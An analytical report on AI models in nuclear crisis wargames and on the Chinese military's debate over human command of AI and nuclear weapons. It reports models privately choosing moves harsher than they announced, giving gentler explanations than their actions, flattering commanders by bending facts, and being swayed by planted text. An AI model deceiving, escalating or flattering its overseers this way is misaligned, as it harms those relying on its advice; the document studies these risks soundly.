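| Neutral scenario | Nuclear share of all actions | Nuclear actions per game | Average escalation score |
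|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 7.08% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

A game with GPT-3.5 contained several hundred actions, so a rate of a fifth of one percent meant an average of more than one nuclear strike per game. Rong and Hu don't mention that GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. In the "neutral" scenario, nobody had attacked yet, but some of the countries had instructions to overturn the existing order, which gave them a reason to start wars.

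None of the models de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. In some runs, escalation rose by more than half in a single day. GPT-3.5, playing Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple as a way to remove the threat from Purple's new weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

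Rivera and colleagues did not have people play the same game, though they note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It was a reasonable warning in 2024 against putting those models in charge of anything.

### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three much more capable models in a game designed around bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that the models couldn't see. To imitate accidents,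 the program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one and told only the side whose move was replaced.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when forecasting the opponent (points) | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Did what it had announced | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
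| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

The models interpreted each other fairly well as long as the opponent kept behaving as before. Claude identified that GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and exploited this. But Claude habitually went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although Claude's private reasoning suggests that it was deliberate. Jervis described leaders who make the same mistake of assuming that the other side thinks as they do.

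The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behavior. In one game with a deadline, Gemini's written reasoning noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike. Gemini still forecast only a nuclear threat, and it lost the game that turn. An adviser isn't much help if it mentions the right danger but plans for something else.

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. Once its moves reached nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had said it would. This won games but is a poor way to deter, because an opponent can't be frightened by a strike that nobody has threatened. An opponent also has no reason to accept an offer of restraint from a player that keeps doing more than it announced. Khrushchev, for example, had to believe that Kennedy would leave Cuba alone after the missiles had gone.

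Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a token one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time. In the terms used earlier, the models worked on p and C but never offered any S, as Kennedy did when he privately promised to remove US missiles from Turkey.

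The game's rules may explain some of this. Territory largely determined the winner, so a concession usually brought a player closer to losing. Real leaders also hate to concede, but they can sometimes call the result a success.

The study's headline figure, that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use, may overstate actual use because it seems to count every move at or above that level, including threats of an all-out strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

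### Can training do the work of caring?

Deterrence can work as if a machine felt pity, as long as the machine has a strong enough aversion to killing people. Developers give chatbots something like this aversion through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. In Rivera and colleagues' table, GPT-4 with this training launched no nuclear weapons, while the version without it launched about 20 per game, though that version was also worse at following instructions in general.

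GPT-5.2 shows how strong such an aversion might be. In games without a deadline, it kept trying to avoid escalation even while it was losing. One game against a copy of itself, over an alliance dispute, lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Under a deadline, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. It still described its strikes as limited to military targets and away from cities, whereas Gemini threatened to destroy the other side's population centres.

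Payne suspects that training gave the model a high threshold, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. That is plausible, but he can't see how OpenAI trained the model, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. If he is right, the aversion fails at about the point where a nuclear power would need it most, when it is losing a war and running out of time. Human leaders might fail there too, but there is no case to test this because no nuclear-armed government has yet faced total defeat by another.

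Payne also suggests that the models are ready to escalate because they feel no fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened in 1962, while a model has nothing to lose. For deterrence, lack of fear may be a more serious gap than lack of empathy. Deterrence depends on frightening someone, so an AGI would have to act as though it feared its country's destruction.

Older research found a similar result. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) cites Emery's finding that replacing human players with computer models in RAND's 1950s wargames led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use. Emery attributed the difference to human players feeling the weight of the decision in a realistic game. Those computer models resembled language models only in that they felt nothing, so the similar result is interesting but hard to interpret.

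### Compared with people

Lamparth and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a proper human comparison. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a simulated crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, the teams decided how an aircraft carrier group should deal with Chinese militia boats. In the second, they planned what to do after an AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams.

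GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on only 9. So the more capable models behaved less like people in this game. Like the experts, all three models responded to whether China was trying to escalate or to keep things as they were, which is a basic form of reading the opponent.

The models did much worse with individuals. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the choices didn't change significantly. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with one another, even when instructed to, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". The 2020 textbook advises studying individual opponents, and a model that simulates pacifists and sociopaths alike couldn't be used for that. These models date from 2023 and 2024, however,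 and the later ones Payne tested did distinguish between their opponents.

The president's orders were to protect American lives first, then the ships, and thirdly to avoid escalation. Oddly, including these orders made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. Perhaps it gave the first order too much weight and the third too little, as an anxious officer might.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues used newer models and less expert people in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). They gave six models the same briefings and choices that students at American universities had received in four training exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about the same as guessing, since each choice had three to six options.

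This is limited evidence against the models, because the researchers didn't measure how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, and the second round had only 45 decisions. A more telling result is that every model chose significantly harsher actions in the second round, while the reasons they gave were mostly about stability and cooperation. Their explanations made them seem gentler than their actions showed them to be.

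### Rigid or erratic?

In the largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that AI models were close to the opposite of rigid. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy and put them to eight American and Chinese models. Each model answered every version of a question five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

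In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. For DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the figure was 42 percent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff officer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of passing that advice up the chain. Otherwise, the officer never learns that the model might have given it.

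Some of this randomness comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Jensen and colleagues used a fairly high temperature. Elbaum and Panter partly repeated Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the model's average escalation score by 48 percent and made the scores vary less from run to run.

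Lowering a model's temperature doesn't remove its sensitivity to wording. Elbaum and Panter got an even bigger drop, 57 percent, by adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting. Nuclear strikes disappeared. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But a similarly short passage could presumably make a model more likely to escalate, and an enemy might get one in front of it through a diplomatic message or a planted document. In Jensen and colleagues' study, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by between 4 and 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

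A model shows flexibility when it changes its advice to suit the country, but not when it gives a different answer to the same question. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The two countries have very different forces and policies, so a good human adviser might also tell them different things. In a smaller test that let models propose their own answers, a quarter of the responses written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

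Consistency doesn't make a model safe, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios. It was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon, though every model did so less than 2 percent of the time.

Such problems also appear when models answer in their own words, though multiple-choice questions might exaggerate or hide them. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five models gave answers that differed in meaning, not just wording, from one run to the next.

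The models are also somewhat rigid. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) mentions a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because it was repeating history. The models in Payne's games never conceded anything, which looks similar. They seem to draw on too narrow a range of moves and then choose among them unpredictably.

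The unpredictability is probably the worse fault for deterrence. An enemy that knows a machine's rules can avoid setting it off, as with the naval blockade that Sacks imagined. Gemini treated its unpredictability as an asset in Payne's games, as some human leaders have, but it won only four of its twelve games against the other models.

### Does the game cause the escalation?

League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a calmer result with a different game. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. The models set their own goals and found ways out of the crisis, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons didn't change this. Then League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war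 followed.

They suggest that the objectives written into a game may cause the escalation more than anything in the models does, but they acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to show this. Even if they are right, the idea isn't entirely reassuring, because a real army would also give its AI objectives, and a general would write something close to "resolve the dispute on our terms". The PLA's broad idea of *weishe* includes forcing an opponent to give way.

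Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data. The models have learned from Schelling, Kahn and other writers who were mostly interested in threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents may have learned to treat the exaggeration as true. If so, Chinese models trained on Chinese military writing might behave differently from American ones, but in Jensen and colleagues' study the most and least escalatory models were both Chinese.

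Some simulations end less dramatically than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining were the most common outcomes, and that nuclear use usually stayed limited. But the bargaining took place "under severe damage".

Nobody dies in any of these games, which is a problem because even human players may be readier to use nuclear weapons in a game than in a war. Researchers could instead compare models' choices with real crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' choices in a dispute over Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The historical record is also biased, however, because none of those disputes ended in a nuclear war, and this may have been due to good judgment or just luck.

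Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly argues that a wargame can expose a model's failures but can't show that the model is safe to use. One nuclear strike in a hundred games is a reason to keep a model away from a launch decision, but a hundred games without one might only mean that nobody tried the right wording or a tight enough deadline.

### From language models to AGI

An AGI wouldn't necessarily share the faults of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies, and results for one version may not hold for the next. An AGI should also be able to read an opponent as Thompson did in 1962. Giving different advice when someone repeats a question is a failure of competence, so it should also happen less often in a more capable system.

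A more capable system wouldn't necessarily care more about the people a strike would kill. It could understand how many would die and still give the number no weight. It could also use its understanding of an enemy's fears to push harder, as Claude did when it detected that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. Whether an AGI held back would depend on what its builders had trained it to value and whether that training had worked. An enemy would have to judge this from outside, with less evidence than Thompson had after years of dealing with Khrushchev.

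## Why does the Chinese military insist on human commanders, and what strains that position?

PLA Daily's main argument for keeping people in command is that only a person can bear responsibility for a war. That argument doesn't depend on how capable the machine is, so it would apply to an AGI as much as to today's software. But PLA Daily has kept repeating it while Xi Jinping has removed nearly all the generals on the Central Military Commission and called for more military AI. It is also an argument about battlefield command, and only parts of it apply to nuclear weapons, where Xi makes the decision.

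### How often the newspaper makes the case

Rong and Hu's preference for human control was not unusual in PLA Daily. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim counted how many of these explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, in operations that use AI.

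| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Give a human commander the final say or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Link AI to the quality of its data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Assertions of human authority rose from just under 5 percent of the newspaper's AI coverage to about 6 percent. But its articles about AI in command roughly tripled over the same years, which explains most of the rise. The newspaper has kept its position without becoming much more insistent about it.

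Lim searched the full text of each article for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", and did not sort the articles by hand. An article with a passing phrase in its last paragraph is therefore counted the same as an essay on the subject, whether or not the writer saw drawbacks in human control. Rong and Hu's article might well be among the 153 for 2025, although they also wrote that withholding authority from AGI would weaken the deterrent. Lim accepts that the counts measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and are no substitute for a close reading of each article.

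The counts don't show what officers privately think either. Lim treats them as evidence of what the institution has committed to, sincerely or not. Even an insincere commitment has some value, because an officer who objects to handing a decision to software can cite eight years of articles in the Central Military Commission's own newspaper.

### Who answers for the machine?

PLA Daily's writers defend human command mainly in operational terms, such as the commander and the battlefield, and rarely argue that command belongs to the party, even though the PLA is a party army. By Lim's count, they use operational terms well over 20 times as often as terms of party control. A typical article from 2025 says that AI can't settle who holds authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A defence ministry spokesman made a similar point about accountability in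 March 2026 while criticising the United States.

Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. An argument about professional responsibility can serve political ends, such as protecting officers from interference by political superiors as well as by algorithms. Party control may also come up less often because nobody writing in PLA Daily needs to argue for it.

The argument from responsibility doesn't fully support the newspaper's conclusion. It implies that some person has to answer for what a machine does, but not that a person has to approve each shot. Suppose a general orders an artillery barrage and a lieutenant picks the wrong village. A court can punish either or both. If software picks the village, nobody can punish the software, but the general could still answer for having used it, just as generals already answer for subordinates whose decisions they never saw.

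That conclusion also requires the premise that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no chance to stop. This seems right for a machine that fires before anyone can look at the target, but less convincing for one that the commander has tested thoroughly and can switch off. PLA Daily's writers seem to accept this, since they describe commanders delegating limited autonomy to weapons while keeping the authority to intervene.

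### What machines can't do yet

Other articles argue for human commanders by pointing to AI's limitations. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* describes one that PLA Daily published on New Year's Eve 2024, three weeks before Rong and Hu's. The PLA Daily article argued that AI has no self-awareness, can't reflect on its own actions and often lacks originality, because it works within boundaries set by its algorithms. It said a human commander can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.

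An AGI would presumably overcome most of these limitations. Whether it would be self-aware is harder to judge, but the only reason the article gives for a commander to need self-awareness is that a machine without it can't take responsibility. So the argument from responsibility is the only one that clearly still applies to an AGI.

The New Year's Eve article also proposes two divisions of labour that are not quite consistent. In the first, "humans plan and AI executes", so if officers plan an air defence and software carries it out, the software may decide when to fire. In the second, machines analyse data and suggest actions, and people make the final decision. The article's own example fits the second, since it notes that even autonomous missile defences usually leave the final decision to a human operator.

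The difference would matter a great deal for nuclear weapons, because both Kahn's Doomsday Machine and a system that carried out a retaliation plan written in peacetime would satisfy "humans plan and AI executes".

### Machines that flatter their commanders

Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that PLA Daily warned in June 2026 about AI models that bend the facts to suit their users, even endorsing blatant errors. The newspaper blamed the way developers train models on human feedback, and called the tendency a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems. Having a human make the final decision does little to solve this problem, because a sycophantic model could distort an assessment and leave out alternatives, confirming the choice of a commander who had already made up his mind. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), in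 the journal *Global Policy*, had already examined the same risk.

Suppose a commander is 70 percent sure that an enemy brigade is retreating, and asks a model that is right 80 percent of the time. If the model agrees, the commander should become about 90 percent sure. But if the model agrees with whatever its user believes, its agreement is no evidence, so the commander should stay at 70 percent. A commander who doesn't realize the model is doing this will become about 90 percent sure anyway.

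This mistake begins with the commander and the machine makes it worse, so insisting on human authority doesn't protect against it. A second adviser who didn't know the commander's view would help, as would a staff officer willing to disagree, though the purges have made disagreement more dangerous.

### Predictions of a machine takeover

PLA Daily has also published writers who expect AI to dominate command eventually. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the newspaper's roughly 370 articles on military theory from 2023 and found that 132 discussed intelligentization. Decision-making was the most common use for AI, appearing in 40 articles, ahead of unmanned weapons in 27.

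These writers warned of weapons escaping control, biased training data, unintended first strikes and battles moving faster than political leaders could follow. Some complained that AI has no ethics, morality or empathy, more than a year before Rong and Hu said that AGI lacks empathy. To address these dangers, these writers usually proposed keeping a human in the loop.

Yet some also expected AI to take over in three phases. First, a commander planning an attack would ask a language model about similar battles in history. Next, the model would write reconnaissance, fire and whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third phase, AI would be used in everything from planning to combat, and would "dominate battlefield decisionmaking". They cited AI's high scores in American law and biology exams as evidence, and inferred that it could surpass most commanders. Exam scores are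 weak evidence of the ability to command troops, but models have improved a great deal since 2023.

Other articles in Takagi's sample said humans would stay supreme until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. This reassures officers about their command over the software of 2023, but not over AGI, which would arrive at around the time human supremacy was expected to end.

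Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders, which is compatible with Takagi's findings. A few essays about a distant third phase would hardly show up among 57,000 articles, and predicting that machines will take over is different from proposing it. Takagi covers only one year but reads for meaning, so the two studies complement each other fairly well.

The tension is older than language models. In May 2021, PLA Daily (2021) said that decisions based on commanders' experience alone already looked slow-witted. It put the time from observing to acting at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost nothing for drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. These figures must refer to finding and hitting a target, since the American government spent months deciding whether to invade Iraq. They are a good reason to automate targeting but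 have little bearing on decisions to start or stop a war.

### What PLA engineers write about

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's review of PLA publications (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found that the Chinese military is preoccupied with speed. Most of the research it reviewed was about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. During the 19 months it covered, PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen these chains.

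An article by members of an air-defence brigade in the command that faces Taiwan appeared two days after Rong and Hu's. It proposed assigning strikes much as a delivery app assigns orders. People would post a list of targets, and software would then compare the available weapons, choose which should fire and close the kill chain "autonomously". A commander would still decide what to hit, but perhaps not when to strike or which weapon to use.

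Human control also weakens as the number of machines grows. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 Chinese television report about researchers who let one person control more than 200 drones. If each drone needed one decision a minute, the operator would have 0.3 seconds for each. At that rate, a person can set the task and recall the swarm, but can't judge individual targets.

Wang and colleagues found little in these publications about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or AI acting outside human control, while Takagi found discussion of two of those problems in the newspaper's 2023 coverage. The findings probably differ because the studies drew on different kinds of text. Most of the 16 journals in the RAND study are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer improving a drone's target recognition has no particular reason to discuss nuclear escalation.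 Wang and colleagues also worked partly from abstracts, and they acknowledge that the PLA may discuss such matters in secret or leave them to civilians. Rong and Hu's article, which falls within the period Wang and colleagues studied, does discuss losing control of AGI, so it was an exception, at least among the PLA's published work.

The review did find support for the argument from responsibility. Liu Kui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, wrote that AI models can't take responsibility for actions, so the people using them must ask the right questions and know the models' limits. PLA Daily made this point with a proverb that a violinist's skill matters more than the quality of the violin. But the PLA has long doubted the skill of its own commanders.

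### Pressure for more AI

In July 2026, during a discussion of military modernisation at a Politburo study session, Xi called for the military to use more AI and autonomous technology. A month later, InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, carried a Bloomberg report on an article by the major general who runs the PLA's Army Engineering University. The general wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. He also thought fairly small investments in new technology could give China "unique" means of strategic deterrence, though his examples were hypersonic weapons, anti-ship missiles and unmanned systems.

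In April 2026, a PLA Daily commentary on the Iran war also said that it was inevitable and necessary for the PLA to embrace AI, according to the summary in Loosley (2026), *China’s military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a “turning point”*. None of this contradicts the doctrine of human command, since a commander can embrace AI and still make the decisions. But an officer who wants promotion now has a stronger reason to be seen using the software than to be seen overruling it.

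The PLA is also buying AI systems. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) draws on thousands of requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Lim summarises the evidence as showing work on prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, tracking submarines and supporting commanders' decisions. A purchase request is better evidence of intentions than a newspaper essay because the buyer has to fund it, but it doesn't show that the product works or that officers trust it.

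### A commission of two

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi had appointed to serve under him on the commission in 2022 were now gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

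Lim argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, and that leaving it empty suggested he was content with it that way. Xi might value loyalty more than readiness, or regard the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that authority runs through him and his personal staff. When the Central Committee met in October, it promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but left him and Xi as the commission's only members, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported. That outcome is consistent with Lim's argument. Caixin counted 33 full and alternate members of the Central Committee expelled from the party, though not all of them were necessarily officers.

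Xi has been filling posts lower down. In August, newly promoted full generals were running some key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior jobs, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that by November, observers had identified new regional commanders from their insignia and their seats at a meeting in Beijing. Lim's description of the wider vacancies, including one estimate that barely a fifth of key posts were permanently filled, may therefore already be somewhat out of date.

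Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* interprets the purges as an attempt to secure absolute political control more than to end corruption. Whatever the motive, the purges weaken PLA Daily's case for human commanders. The newspaper says experienced officers are irreplaceable, but Xi has been appointing others in their place or leaving their posts vacant.

### Can software make up for weak officers?

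Bresnick and colleagues suggest that both the purges and the purchases happen because China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command. The leaders may therefore look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. According to The Decoder, the researchers see over-reliance on such systems as an escalation risk and contrast it with the American requirement for appropriate human judgment.

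The PLA's self-criticism gives the idea some support. The army uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who can't assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. A decision aid could plausibly help with all five. Wang and colleagues treat this use of AI as something to watch for, not as an established policy. That caution seems right, because armies with excellent officers buy decision aids too.

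Lim replies first that PLA Daily rejects substituting AI for commanders, so Xi would be imposing it on an institution that has argued for years that commanders are indispensable. This objection is fairly weak because the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, and he could change its line. More importantly, he wouldn't have to. A nervous new brigade commander who always accepts the software's first recommendation still formally has the final say, so PLA Daily's articles about human authority would remain true. Bresnick and colleagues are concerned with who does the thinking, which PLA Daily's position on who signs the order doesn't address.

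Lim's second, much better reply is that decision aids depend on what units report about their readiness, supplies and personnel, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had also warned that subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership. Lim adds that the AI would learn from the filtered intelligence. The commission knows that officers fake results, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

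Inflated reports could seriously weaken deterrence. Suppose China's leaders value an island at 10 points and expect to lose 7 if they attack. With honest reports, they would see a 50 percent chance of taking it, an expected gain of 5, and would hold back. If inflated reports lead the software to forecast a 90 percent chance, the expected gain is 9 and an attack looks worthwhile. A better model wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the reports people gave it. Deterrence would fail even though the other side's threat was credible and the leaders were weighing their losses carefully.

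The problem does not affect some military AI. A system that tracks submarines, for example, learns from sonar readings rather than from reports that officers might distort out of fear for their careers. Lim says the danger is greatest in the tools meant to compensate for weak commanders, because they rely most on human reporting.

PLA Daily often discusses bad data. Its writers have warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, and the number of articles mentioning "data fabrication" rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article connecting the pressure that purges put on officers to the quality of the data used to train military AI. The obvious reason is that making this connection would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Officers may well understand the connection but be unable to publish it, and Lim thinks this is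 damaging enough because it prevents them from working on the problem openly.

### The AI commander in the laboratory

PLA researchers have given an AI supreme command of forces from every branch of the military, but only in large computer wargames. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes this "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, where Rong and Hu also worked. The researchers modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personalities and flaws.

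The details may not be reliable. Chen's *South China Morning Post* article relies on a paper in a Chinese command and simulation journal. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the newspaper badly misrepresented an earlier paper from what appears to be the same journal.

In the AGI article, Rong and Hu thought that human nature would be very difficult for AI to reproduce fully. But if Chen's description is right, researchers at their own college were trying to copy a commander's temperament, including its weaknesses, presumably because an opponent who makes human mistakes is better practice than one who plays perfectly. Imitating a rash general's choices in a game is far from having a general's culture and values, but it might be enough for deterrence, since an enemy responds to what a commander does.

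Chen says the machine must stay in the laboratory because of the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Drones and robotic dogs at the front, by contrast, are getting more freedom to move and fire. So despite the 20-to-one ratio in Lim's count, the reason for excluding AI from command of the whole army is political. Even a machine that won every wargame would be excluded, because it would still be outside the party's chain of command.

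### From battlefield command to nuclear weapons

PLA Daily's articles are mostly about officers who fight battles, but the Central Military Commission decides whether China uses nuclear weapons. In practice, that now means Xi decides.

The argument from responsibility changes at that level. The prospect of a court-martial may make a brigade commander more careful, but nobody in China can put Xi on trial, and after a nuclear war there might be no court left. He could still bear responsibility in another sense, because he would have to live with the decision and his own country would suffer from it. Rong and Hu object on similar grounds to machines deciding matters of life and death in which they have no stake. Having a stake is a moral reason for a human to decide, but it doesn't guarantee that the human will decide well.

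Battlefield originality matters less because an order to retaliate needs no clever manoeuvre, although the bargaining before it might. Experience matters in a different way, because Xi would rely on others to tell him whether a warning was real and what would follow from each choice. Now that Liu Zhenli is gone, the only general left on the commission has a background in investigating officers. Joel Wuthnow, whom Lim cites, expects the greater danger in the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to argue with Xi if he is too optimistic about a war. Sycophantic software would then reinforce views that his generals were already endorsing.

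The purge might also lead an American planner to see a better chance of avoiding retaliation, because two commission members are easier to kill than seven and China hasn't said publicly who could give the order if both were dead. That would strengthen the case for a Chinese dead hand.

Xi could reduce that danger by naming deputies with authority to launch, but he would have to trust generals, and he has just removed five of the six closest to him. A leader in that position might find a machine attractive because it can't plot against him, but he would still have to trust the officers and engineers who build and maintain it and supply its data.

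## What has China promised about human control of nuclear weapons?

China has promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping agreed to this with Joe Biden in November 2024, in a one-sentence commitment. It rules out an AGI that decides by itself to launch, but it lets China use AI for nearly everything that leads up to the decision. Nobody outside China can check whether Beijing keeps the promise, though there are fairly good reasons to expect it will.

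### One sentence from Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser called the affirmation the first such statement by the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

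A readout is a government's summary of a conversation. Nobody signed this one and no legislature ratified it. The sentence didn't define its terms or provide for inspections or penalties. It is a political promise that international law almost certainly doesn't oblige either country to keep. Biden left office two months later. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is also only a declaration, but Chinese leaders have repeated it for sixty years.

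Beijing had reasons to refuse. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published four months before the Lima meeting, pointed out that the United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises in 2022. Washington would be asking China for a concession while offering nothing new in return. Xi agreed anyway, probably because the promise required him to change little. His base commanders already needed an order from the Central Military Commission to fire, and he has shown no wish to share the power to give that order with anyone.

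The American promise of 2022 was broader than the one in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing a president's decision or carrying it out. "Informing" would cover much of the intelligence and advice behind the decision.

### Everything around the decision

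Biden and Xi's statement on human control didn't mention early warning, targeting or advice. If China's satellites detected missiles heading for its silos, software could classify the launch as an attack, estimate how many Chinese missiles would survive, pick targets for a counterstrike and show Xi three options. If he chose one, a human would have controlled the decision, at least on an ordinary reading of the statement. Biden and Xi also didn't mention using AI to find the other side's missiles or break into its command network, which Chinese researchers seem to fear more than an American machine with its own launch authority.

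Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a similar point in a June 2026 collection from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre. Qi writes that large powers are embedding AI at every stage of a complicated system of people and machines, so the hard part isn't whether AI controls the launch button or replaces the person who decides.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, argues in the same collection that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic and might sacrifice real benefits. Sun would prefer the two countries to divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps, assess the risk of AI in each, and look for further red lines both could accept. That seems sensible, since software that filters out false alarms is much less worrying than software that transmits a launch order. But it would require each side to describe some of its most secret procedures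 to the other.

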